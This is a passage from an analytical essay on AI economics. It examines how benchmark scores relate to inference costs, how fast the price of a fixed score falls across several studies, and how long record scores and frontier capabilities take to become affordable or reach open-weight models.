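| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the same model, the best Provider Adapter result scores 37 points higher than the best Standard result and costs 28% less. Anyone who plotted only those two scores, without naming the harness, would credit the model with an improvement that came from the software around it. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

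Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both harnesses, and in the Standard harness it scored at least as high as each of the other five. Higher effort usually costs more. The pattern was probably reversed here because a model that plans badly makes more moves and has to reread the record of the game at each one. For an agent, then, raising the effort setting may either increase or reduce the cost.

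OpenAI had complained about the official Standard harness before Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed the history, it scored 38.3% and used a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI argued that its products never run that way.

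ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal harness for every company is the only like-for-like comparison, and that a truly general system should be able to handle it. But the same interface may not suit every model equally well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available for Claude.

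The Provider Adapter figures are more useful to a customer deciding what to buy, because companies sell their models with these features switched on. Measuring a trend over time requires the same harness at both ends. Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, and Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase. The widely quoted increase from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes the two harnesses, as does the ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's list of results.

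### Artificial Analysis's cost per task

The ARC-AGI tests are narrow, and a company may do well on them without being good value elsewhere. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores on several benchmarks (ten in early 2026) and reports the average cost per task. The table gives its figures for summer 2026. The Claude figures come from a June update by Artificial Analysis (2026). The GPT-5.6 figures come from the July announcement of GPT-5.6, which gives the costs of Terra and Luna as percentages below Sol's. The last row comes from a chart that Willison described a few weeks later.

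| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | about $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | about $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max) | 50 | about $0.03 |

Fable 5 extended the frontier to the right, scoring four points higher than Opus 4.8 for 83% more money. A month later, Sol came within a point of Fable 5's score at a third of the cost, which also meant it scored higher than Opus 4.8 for less money. DeepSeek's model then moved the cheap end of the frontier sharply to the left, as other models with similar scores cost about ten times as much.

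The top of this frontier is very flat. Going from DeepSeek's model to Sol adds nine points and multiplies the cost by 37, and the next point, from Sol to Fable 5, triples the cost. Whether nine points is a small difference depends on the work, because the index, like the ECI, has no natural unit. Fable 5 also led the June ranking while it was briefly unavailable to buy.

In September Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both 53 on a new version of the index, and Claude Opus 5 51. The cost frontier included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI, with OpenAI's making up most of it. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used fewer output tokens than almost any other model of similar ability, but Astra's tokens are expensive, so its advantage is smaller in dollars than in tokens. By November the ranking had changed again, and Artificial Analysis'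 *Comparison of Models* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind.

For agents that write software, the company runs a separate Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with its harness. Sol led it in July with 80 points, using OpenAI's own Codex. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by someone from Artificial Analysis, reports that the leading combination at that time cost over $4 a task, while Cursor's command-line tool with the Composer 2.5 model cost under 50 cents. Scoring the pair together makes sense for buyers, because the design of the harness can greatly affect how many tokens are used, but it makes the index less suitable for measuring progress in models.

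A leaderboard that shows cost beside score doesn't hold cost constant. ARC Prize's contest comes closer to a controlled test because every entry has to run within the same tight limit on computing, so its winning score is in effect a vertical slice of the chart. A limit on a leaderboard can also hide part of the chart. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, and the record run of o3-preview cost $456,000. If applied strictly, the rule would remove the results that extend the frontier to the right.

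### What the cost column can leave out

Most published costs use list prices, which can shift a model's position on the chart considerably, as o3-preview shows. Discounts also matter, but more for some tests than others. OpenAI's batch service would halve the cost of puzzles that a model answers in one go, but it would help little in a game where each move has to wait for the result of the last. Caching saves the most on agent tasks and little on single-answer puzzles. Artificial Analysis began counting cached input tokens in its costs only in June 2026, so earlier figures for the same model may not be comparable with later ones.

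A cost per attempt also understates the cost of a finished job if some attempts fail. When each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and someone retries until it works, the average cost of a success is

cost per completed task = c / p

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) estimates the cost per completed task for an agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. Claude Mythos 5 costs $1.20 per attempt, which becomes $1.33 per completed task at a 90% success rate and $1.85 at 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.26 per attempt and $0.41 per completed task at 65%, so it is still much cheaper when retries are the only added cost.

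However, a failure can cost more than the tokens it uses, and PitchBook uses a figure of $17 for that extra cost. At a 65% success rate, a model fails a little over half a time per success, which would add about $9 to each completed task. Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65% would then cost about $9.60 per completed task, and Mythos 5 at 90% about $3.20. These success rates are only illustrations. PitchBook assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which real models don't. The formula also assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, but a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again for the same reason.

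Unreported runs are another hidden cost. The twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 together, and the one behind the 99.9% headline cost $18,817. ARC Prize published all twelve, so readers can see that the Provider Adapter scores differ by only about three points and that "high" may have beaten "max" by luck. A company that published only its best run would report a slightly flattering score and hide what the other runs cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores on the public sets, and the foundation says it can't vouch for those scores.

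Companies have more control over the comparisons they publish themselves. OpenAI says that on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, Sol at medium effort beat Fable 5 by 11.4 points for about a quarter of the estimated cost. Sol's lead at its best setting was 13.1 points, so the extra effort added less than two points. OpenAI chose the test and the settings and estimated what its competitor's model cost to run, though the comparison may well be fair.

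Finally, the test can change. Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in June and 50 on the September version, while Sol fell from 59 to 47, though neither model had become worse. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show the best score falling from 60 to 53, although better models had come out in between. The gap between Fable 5 and Sol also grew from one point to three. ARC Prize changed the instructions in its ARC-AGI-3 harness when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it left the six earlier models' scores unchanged because rerunning those models would have cost about $40,000.

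## How fast a given score becomes cheaper

The price of a fixed score is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a stated score on a benchmark:

P(s, t) = lowest cost per question among models on sale at date t that score at least s

The fastest published estimate of how quickly the price of a given score falls is 900-fold a year, while one index of AI prices shows no fall in the first half of 2026. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study prices and which models it counts, and some comes from the statistics.

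### The price of a score, a token and a bill

Suppose the cheapest model that scores 70% on some test costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per question, so a question costs 10 cents. A year later, a new model gets the same score at the same price per token but needs only 1,000 tokens per question, so the cost of a question has fallen tenfold, to 1 cent. If a customer then gives the new model a programming job that takes 200,000 tokens, that request costs $2, or 20 times what a test question cost a year earlier.

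Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning has opened up harder tasks, which often take more steps and so cost a lot to run, even though the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. A company that takes on these tasks can therefore spend more on AI even as the scores it used to pay for get cheaper to reach.

Researchers report the fall in price in different units, such as halving times and yearly factors. A price that halves every *h* months falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, so halving every two months means a 64-fold fall each year.

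### Prices per token

In 2025 Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price per token at which any model could match them. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each price over time. The price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

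The fitted lines are steeper than some of the actual price declines. In the GPT-4 example, the price fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, a decline of about 26-fold a year. The fitted line gives 40-fold a year because it starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

The 900-fold rate matches the line for GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same test. That line is based on four prices over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold. The yearly rate is what the fall would have been if the price had kept dropping at that pace for another five months. The last price is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Without Phi 4, the lowest price in the data would be 18 cents, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, and the fall from first price to last would be about 160-fold a year instead of about 1,200-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest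 falls were the most recent and might not last.

None of the models that set these record lows was a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models write answers of broadly similar length, so the price per token was a reasonable proxy for the price of an answer. It's a poor proxy for reasoning models because their answers vary much more in length.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both the length of answers and the chance that they are wrong. It measures the expected cost of a correct answer, which, like the cost per completed task, is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

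Suppose an ordinary model costs 2 cents per attempt at a hard problem and succeeds one time in ten, while a reasoning model costs 12 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. A correct answer costs 20 cents on average from the ordinary model and about 13 cents from the reasoning model, so the reasoning model is cheaper per correct answer. On easy problems, the reasoning is wasted. For two-digit addition, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

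Erol and colleagues made this calculation separately for each problem. Suppose a model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest. The formula gives the unsolved problems an infinite cost because no number of retries will solve them, even though the average accuracy of 50% suggests that a correct answer takes two attempts. Erol and colleagues therefore capped the cost of each problem at the price of hiring an expert to solve it. With 1-cent attempts and a $10 expert, the average cost for this test would be about $5 per problem.

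The cap has a large effect on the results. On the 2024 AIME, a customer who could use GPT-4o or an expert would pay an average of $14.01 per problem. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 lowered this to $2.85, and replacing it with o3-mini lowered it to $2.03. Attempts at these problems usually cost cents, so most of the $14.01 must be the expert's fee for problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve. The saving came mainly from solving more problems rather than from reaching the same score for less.

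Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to hard mathematics problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The cost fell about 25-fold per year on a set of 500 MATH problems, but only about 3-fold per year on the AIME. Reasoning models drove most of this progress, despite their longer answers. Common ways of spending more on an existing model, such as taking a majority vote over its answers or asking it to revise its work, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

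### Two coding tests

A 2025 analysis of two programming tests, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot, used the cost of whole tasks, so it also captures changes in answer length. In June 2023, matching GPT-4's score on WeirdML cost about 60 cents a task. Two years later, the open model Llama 3.3 70B could do it for about 0.14 cents, more than 400 times cheaper.

The analysis identified the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five percentage points, and expressed every later cost as a fraction of the first. In the pooled data, cost halved about every two months, a roughly 64-fold drop per year.

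As in the MIT study, the estimate depends on how the regression treats the scatter in the data. Assuming all the error is in the costs gives a halving time of 2.4 months, and assuming it is all in the dates gives 1.7 months, so the cost falls between 33-fold and about 145-fold a year. Aider Polyglot, with only about a year of data, gives halving times from 2.4 months down to 1.0, or 31-fold to more than 3,000-fold a year. Even with the same models and tests, the treatment of error can change the estimated yearly rate by a factor of 100.

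The WeirdML costs are also what it cost to run the models in the summer of 2025, applied back to each model's release date. This makes little difference for proprietary models, whose prices rarely change. Companies that host open models may have cut their prices since the models were released, but open models had little effect on the results before 2025.

### Roodman's measurement of five benchmarks

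Roodman's September 2026 report for Epoch AI is broader than the earlier studies. It covers about three years of costs per question on five benchmarks, which test mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess.

According to Roodman and Bye's summary of the report, the price of a fixed score fell by about 47% per quarter. That leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. Prices fell faster on the mathematics tests (50% to 52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year) than on the games (39% to 43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year).

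Their main example is the GPQA Diamond score whose price fell from 30 cents a question to $0.0004. They put the score at 75% and the fall at 725-fold in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than their average. They call the earlier model o3, although the release date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini. Pplware's figure of 81% for the same score would match theirs if they had corrected for guessing, since that correction lowers a raw score of 81% to about 75% on a test with four options per question.

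The price of a score falls fastest when the score is new. Roodman and Bye report that it falls 66% a quarter at first, which would be 75-fold over a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They don't give the path in between, but if the rate slowed evenly on a logarithmic scale, the price would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. By this estimate, a typical score would be about 135 times cheaper after 18 months, so the 725-fold example is unusual even for a new score.

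This slowdown explains part of the disagreement between the published rates. A study that follows recent records for a few months will find prices falling much faster than one that follows old scores for years. The 900-fold estimate comes from a score that GPT-4o had set only seven months earlier. Averages such as 13-fold and the MIT study's 5- to 10-fold also depend on the mix of new and old scores.

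Cheaper hardware can account for only a small part of the fall in the price of a given score. Roodman and Bye say that this price has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. They appear to be comparing the two on a logarithmic scale, in which case hardware contributed about a sixth of the fall, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. The remaining 8- or 9-fold a year would have to come from better models, more efficient ways to run them, and lower profit margins.

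### Zhu's index of the whole market

Zhu found a much slower fall using the tools that economists use for computers and other products whose quality keeps improving. His regression covers every model in his data that was on sale, whether or not it was good value:

log(price per token) = a + β × capability + month effect

Capability is an estimate from many benchmarks, calculated much like the ECI. The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how the price changes when capability is held constant. Zhu let β vary over time by fitting the regression to 13 months at a time and joining the results.

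From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. A second index, which tracks each model's price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, fell only 7% a year.

The two indices differ because companies usually release a better model at a similar price rather than cut the price of an existing one. The average listed price rose slightly over the period, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. The 40% is therefore an estimate of what this extra capability was worth to buyers.

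Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025. o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 contributed much of the first drop, and two small versions of GPT-5 contributed most of the second. From January to July 2026 the log of the index rose by 0.05 (interval −0.19 to 0.28), so the data are compatible with no change or a moderate fall.

An earlier version of Zhu's paper put the yearly fall at 0.73 and concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. That rate was higher partly because the August 2026 prices came from a different source. The median price change was zero among the 203 models he could price in both July and August, so he removed August from the main result. The task finding depended on the length of the regression window, since the price per task fell more slowly than the price per token with seven-month windows but faster with 13-month windows. Zhu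 has withdrawn the finding, which leaves it unclear whether the average price of a completed task is rising or falling.

### What each buyer is buying

The estimates look less contradictory when set beside what they measure:

| What the buyer pays for | Models that count | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| A token from a model with a given score | The cheapest | 9- to 900-fold |
| A correct answer in hard mathematics, with an expert as fallback | The cheapest for each problem | About 3- to 25-fold |
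| A WeirdML task at a given score | The cheapest | About 64-fold |
| A question at a given score, on five tests | The cheapest | 13-fold |
| A token at a given overall capability | All models in the data | 1.7-fold |
| A token from the same model as before | Models on sale in both months | 1.07-fold |

Suppose four equally capable models all cost $10 per million tokens, and a fifth, just as capable, appears at 10 cents. The lowest price falls 100-fold. The average price falls only 2.5-fold, to about $4, if the average is a geometric mean, as in a regression on log prices. An index that follows the original four models doesn't fall at all. If the new model needs twice as many tokens as the others, the lowest price per question falls 50-fold.

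Roodman's 13-fold cost reduction applies to a customer who wants a certain score on a certain kind of question and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Zhu's 1.7-fold reduction is closer to what a customer gets by choosing from the whole list of models without looking for bargains. A customer who never switches models gets almost no reduction.

The choice between the cheapest model and the average one can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models and found declines far below 13-fold. The lowest price per token fell about 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among models above the threshold for the top quarter of that month's range.

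Token use could account for much of the rest of the gap. Roodman counts cost per question, so his figures include the savings from newer models that need fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. A low price is also easier to achieve on one test than for broad ability, since the cheapest model that passes a chemistry exam may be poor at other work. No one has yet worked out how much of the gap each cause explains.

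The gap is smaller for models that people use heavily. Zhu had usage data for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. In 2025 their quality-adjusted price per token fell about 7-fold, or about 22-fold when he gave more weight to models that processed more tokens. Both estimates have wide intervals that include 13-fold. They cover one marketplace in one year and use a simpler regression than his main one. Still, they suggest that the slow average includes many listings that few people buy.

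### Whether the fall has sped up since 2024

Applied to cost, the acceleration claim is that the price of a fixed score has fallen faster since 2024 than it did before. Roodman and Bye's rougher evidence for the years since 2021 suggests a fairly steady rate of decline. The fastest falls in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis were the most recent, which seems to suggest acceleration. However, those falls were for newly achieved scores, whose price tends to fall fastest in any period, so a fair comparison would use scores of the same age.

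This comparison can be made roughly with prices published by Epoch AI. The table shows how far the price per million tokens fell within a year of the release of the model that set each score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Score set by | Test | First price | Lowest price within a year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Nov 2021 | MMLU | $60.00 | $20.00 | 3-fold |
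| GPT-3.5, Nov 2022 | MMLU | $20.00 | $0.75 | 27-fold |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | MMLU | $37.50 | $15.00 | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | GPQA Diamond | $37.50 | $0.50 | 75-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 | MMLU | $15.00 | $3.50 | 4-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 | GPQA Diamond | $15.00 | $2.19 | 7-fold |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 62-fold |

There is no clear trend. The 2.5-fold and 75-fold falls both start from GPT-4 on the same day, so the choice of test matters more than the year. The last row covers only about nine months because the data end in February 2025, and it again depends on Phi 4.

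Tracking a single score can give the impression of a slowdown. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell about 14-fold a year up to March 2023, 12-fold a year over the next 13 months, and less than 4-fold a year from April to October 2024. By then a very small model could match GPT-3, so the price had little room to fall further.

A better test would fit a formula to many scores at once:

yearly fall in log price = effect of the score's age + h × date

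A positive *h* would mean that the price of scores of the same age is falling faster than it used to. But a score's age equals the current date minus the date when a model first reached it. If recent records also start from more inflated prices than older ones did, no regression can fully separate that effect from the effects of age and current date. Researchers would have to assume that records from different years are otherwise alike. They could try this with Roodman's published data, although it covers only a short period before April 2024.

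Quality-adjusted indices don't show a speed-up either. Zhu cites an OECD index that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 a year in logarithms. His own estimates for the following 18 months range from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, depending on the method. The OECD index covers more kinds of AI than his, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The evidence therefore fits a fast and fairly steady fall in the cost of reaching a given score, with no good sign of acceleration. But the scatter between tests would probably have hidden a moderate change, such as the rate going from 10-fold to 15-fold a year in 2024.

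### Objections to the price series

Contamination and tuning are a particular problem when measuring the price of a fixed score, because choosing the cheapest model that passes a test favours small models trained on its questions or heavily on similar ones. Their scores overstate how well they do on other tasks.

When Zhu removed the six benchmarks that gave suspicious results in his checks, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the yearly fall in his index shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval around the new figure includes a price rise. When he took the capability estimates at face value instead of allowing for their errors, removing the benchmarks shrank the yearly fall from 0.89 to 0.38. The removal changed the distances between models, which determine how much a buyer gains from a better one. Zhu notes that something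 other than contamination may have caused the suspicious results, so the comparison measures how much the result depends on those six benchmarks.

Tuning probably doesn't explain most of the much larger fall in the price of a fixed score. Developers have little reason to tune their models for WeirdML, an obscure test of unusual problems, yet the cost of a fixed score on it fell faster than Roodman's average. Costs fell more slowly on his game benchmarks, by 7- to 10-fold a year. That rate may be a better guide to tasks that developers care less about, although costs could also fall more slowly for games than for mathematics for other reasons.

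Another objection is that AI companies sell below cost. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices.

However, a subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it grows as a share of cost. If companies charged the full cost at first and half of it two years later, a 13-fold yearly fall in prices would correspond to a 9-fold yearly fall in costs. To produce the whole decline, the subsidy would have to reach more than 99% of the cost within two years.

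Falling prices may also reflect shrinking profit margins. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the falls to competition as well as greater efficiency. Prices for open models should stay close to cost, so they provide a partial check. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that these prices fell significantly less than prices across all models, and that the rates differed less between weak and strong models. This suggests some of the steepest falls reflect pricing decisions by companies with proprietary models. But list prices leave out discounts. Zhu argues that these have grown, so many customers' prices fell faster than list prices did.

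Roodman and Bye suggest that new scores get cheaper so quickly because of early scarcity. The first company to reach a score can charge a premium until others catch up. Suppose the underlying technology improves at the later rate of 32% a quarter from the start, and a shrinking premium explains the rest of the price decline. With the even slowdown assumed earlier, the first price would have to be about 16 times what the technology alone would justify. A markup that large seems unlikely across five benchmarks. The first model to reach a score is also often larger than it needs to be, and developers can later train a smaller one that matches it and costs less to run.

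Premiums still complicate any claim about acceleration. If companies began charging more for their best models after 2024, prices would have further to fall, and the decline would look faster even if technical progress had not sped up.

Another commenter on the article, Mira, objected that a benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries, the surrounding software, and the person who approves the result. She expects the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. If an answer costs $0.30 to generate and $5 to check, cutting the generation cost to $0.0004 reduces the total by less than 6%.

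## How long a record score takes to become affordable

When a model sets a record at a high price, people with less to spend have to wait until some system reaches the same score at a price they can pay. For a score *s* and a cost limit *c* per task, that wait is the lag:

lag = (first date any system reaches s for c or less) − (first date any system reaches s at any cost)

How long a record score takes to become affordable depends on the spending limit per task as well as the score. o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. It took 11 months for that score to become available at $50 a puzzle or less, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, and 14 months at $1 or less, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

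### A formula for the lag

Suppose the record costs *C* per task and the price of that score falls by a factor *r* each year. After *L* years the price is C / rᴸ. Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *L* gives

lag = ln(C/c) / ln(r) years

If the record costs $100 and the limit is $1, the lag is 2 years when *r* is 10, about 1.8 years when *r* is 13 (Roodman's average), and 2.9 years when *r* is 5 (the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues give). A 10,000-fold gap takes only twice as long to close as a 100-fold gap, because the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the gap.

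Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year once the score is two years old. At the initial pace, a hundredfold cost gap would close in 13 months. If the decline slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, closing it takes about 16 months. A 10,000-fold gap would take just over two years at the initial pace, but more than four if the decline slows this way and then continues at 4.7-fold a year.

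The formula greatly overestimates the time for o3-preview. Its record cost $4,560 a puzzle, so with prices falling 13-fold a year, it should have taken 3.3 years to reach $1, but it took 14 months. o3-preview got that score by making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. Records that depend on so many attempts probably get cheaper unusually fast, since a somewhat better model needs far fewer.

### When peak and affordable capability move apart

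If every record costs the same, the best affordable score rises as fast as the record and trails it by a constant lag. If each record costs more than the last, the lag grows.

In the invented example below, the record score rises by 15 points a year and the cost of reaching it triples each year. The price of any given score falls tenfold a year, and the limit stays at $1.

| Year of record | Score | Cost per task | Lag (years) | Year it costs $1 |
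|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | $10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 165 | $30 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 180 | $90 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 195 | $270 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Records arrive a year apart, but they become affordable about 1.48 years apart, so the best score for $1 rises by only about 10 points a year. In general, if the cost of setting a record grows by a factor *k* each year, each new year's record has a lag that is ln(k)/ln(r) years longer than the last. One year of record-setting therefore takes 1 + ln(k)/ln(r) years to reach people with a fixed budget:

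affordable rate = peak rate / (1 + ln(k)/ln(r))

The earlier toy model gives the same result. When its cost per task rose tenfold a year, the record gained 13 points a year. The price of a fixed score fell 40-fold a year, so the formula gives 13 / 1.625, or 8 points a year, which matches the model's gain at an unchanged cost.

In the MIT data, the cost of running the record-holder rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. With *r* at 10, affordable progress would run at 0.68 of the peak rate for *k* = 3 and 0.44 for *k* = 18. Epoch AI puts the peak rate since April 2024 at about 15 ECI points a year, so the affordable rate would be about 10 points a year at the lower *k* and about 7 at the higher. The peak rate before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, so affordable progress would show some acceleration only at the lower *k*. The affordable rate would match that earlier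 rate if record costs grew about 7.5-fold a year.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes *r* and *k* are constant, although prices fall more slowly with age. It also takes both factors from single benchmarks and applies them to an index of many. Finally, it assumes record costs did not grow before 2024, which is probably wrong. If they had already been tripling every year, the old affordable rate would have been about 5.4 points, so even 7 points would be an acceleration.

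A better score doesn't always cost more. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index for about the same cost, according to a passage that Willison quotes. OpenAI later listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less per token than the original Astra. A few releases like these would lower *k* considerably.

### What runs on a gaming computer

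In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single high-end gaming graphics card to match frontier performance. This measure holds the hardware fixed instead of the price. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. The card's memory has to hold the model's parameters, a working record of the text so far, and some overhead. With the parameters compressed to about half a byte each, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters.

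Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models under the limit and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average time gap between them. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after o1 scored 75%.

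Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from May 2026 allows a rough update. It gives a score of 144.9 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026. The first model to pass that score was o3 in April 2025, so the lag was about 10 months, still within a year. But the interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, which is wide enough to change the lag by several months.

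These lags give little sign that cheap models are falling behind. On LM Arena, models that fit on a gaming card were improving faster than frontier models, by 125 points a year against 80. But some of that gain came from a better card, because Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28 billion parameters to 40 billion when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090.

The study also holds the hardware constant but not the amount of computation per answer. Epoch AI cites earlier findings that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. On a home computer, the main drawback of a longer answer is the wait, which none of these scores include. Longer answers also need more memory. Epoch AI allowed for 8,000 tokens of text, but notes that some reasoning models average 20,000, which would more than double the memory needed for the working record. By Epoch AI's figures, that would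 leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, expects a longer delay for the latest models. In a talk (AI Engineer, 2026), he predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model, and he called this forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, a few months after the best closed models of similar ability, so the full lag behind the frontier would be more than a year and a half.

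### The lag of open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged 4 months, or 8 points.

The 4-month lag depends on a generous test. For each day, Epoch AI matched the best open model to the latest record-holder that was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to 6 months. That agrees better with the 8-point gap, which takes about 6 months to close at 15 points a year.

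In the worked example with *k* = 3, the lag of newly affordable scores grows by about 4 months every calendar year. The open-weight lag grew by one month between the two studies, but the increase may be noise, since the first figure is an average over nearly three years and the second over only five months. The price of running open models can also rise, because their developers can make them larger and let them reason for longer. A steady open-weight lag is therefore compatible with a growing lag at $1 a task.

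Most published lags are also measured backwards, from a cheap or open model to the older model it has matched. *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem with DeepSeek's R1, which matched a score that o1-preview had set 4.3 months earlier. One could call 4.3 months the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or in January 2025, when R1 did. The choice of date matters if the lag is growing. In year 4 of the worked example, the record from year 2 has just become affordable, after two years, but the record set in year 4 will take nearly three.

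yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a real case. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before. By then Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4 months were no guide to how long an open model would take to cover the other nine points.

These measurements also have a smaller bias, which *How far behind are open models?* calls a winner's curse. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, so its recorded date is a little too early. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result and makes the gap look longer than it is.

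Lags are longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. On cyber tasks, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for other open models. So even within one field, it isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

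### Cheaper siblings of the record models

Companies also release cheaper models that they say come close to their own record-setting ones. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, and Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to its more expensive Fable 5.1. List prices, which are per token rather than per task, show a similar ratio for OpenAI's product line. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor blog post, lists GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, at $10 per million output tokens and Astra at $50. According to CloudZero, Fable 5.1 has the same list price as Astra.

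When prices fall tenfold a year, a fivefold fall takes more than eight months. Astra came out on 3 September, so if OpenAI's claim is right, this fivefold fall took less than a month. The underlying technology can't have improved that much in a few weeks. OpenAI more likely already knew how to build a smaller model of nearly the same ability, or had charged a premium for the larger one.

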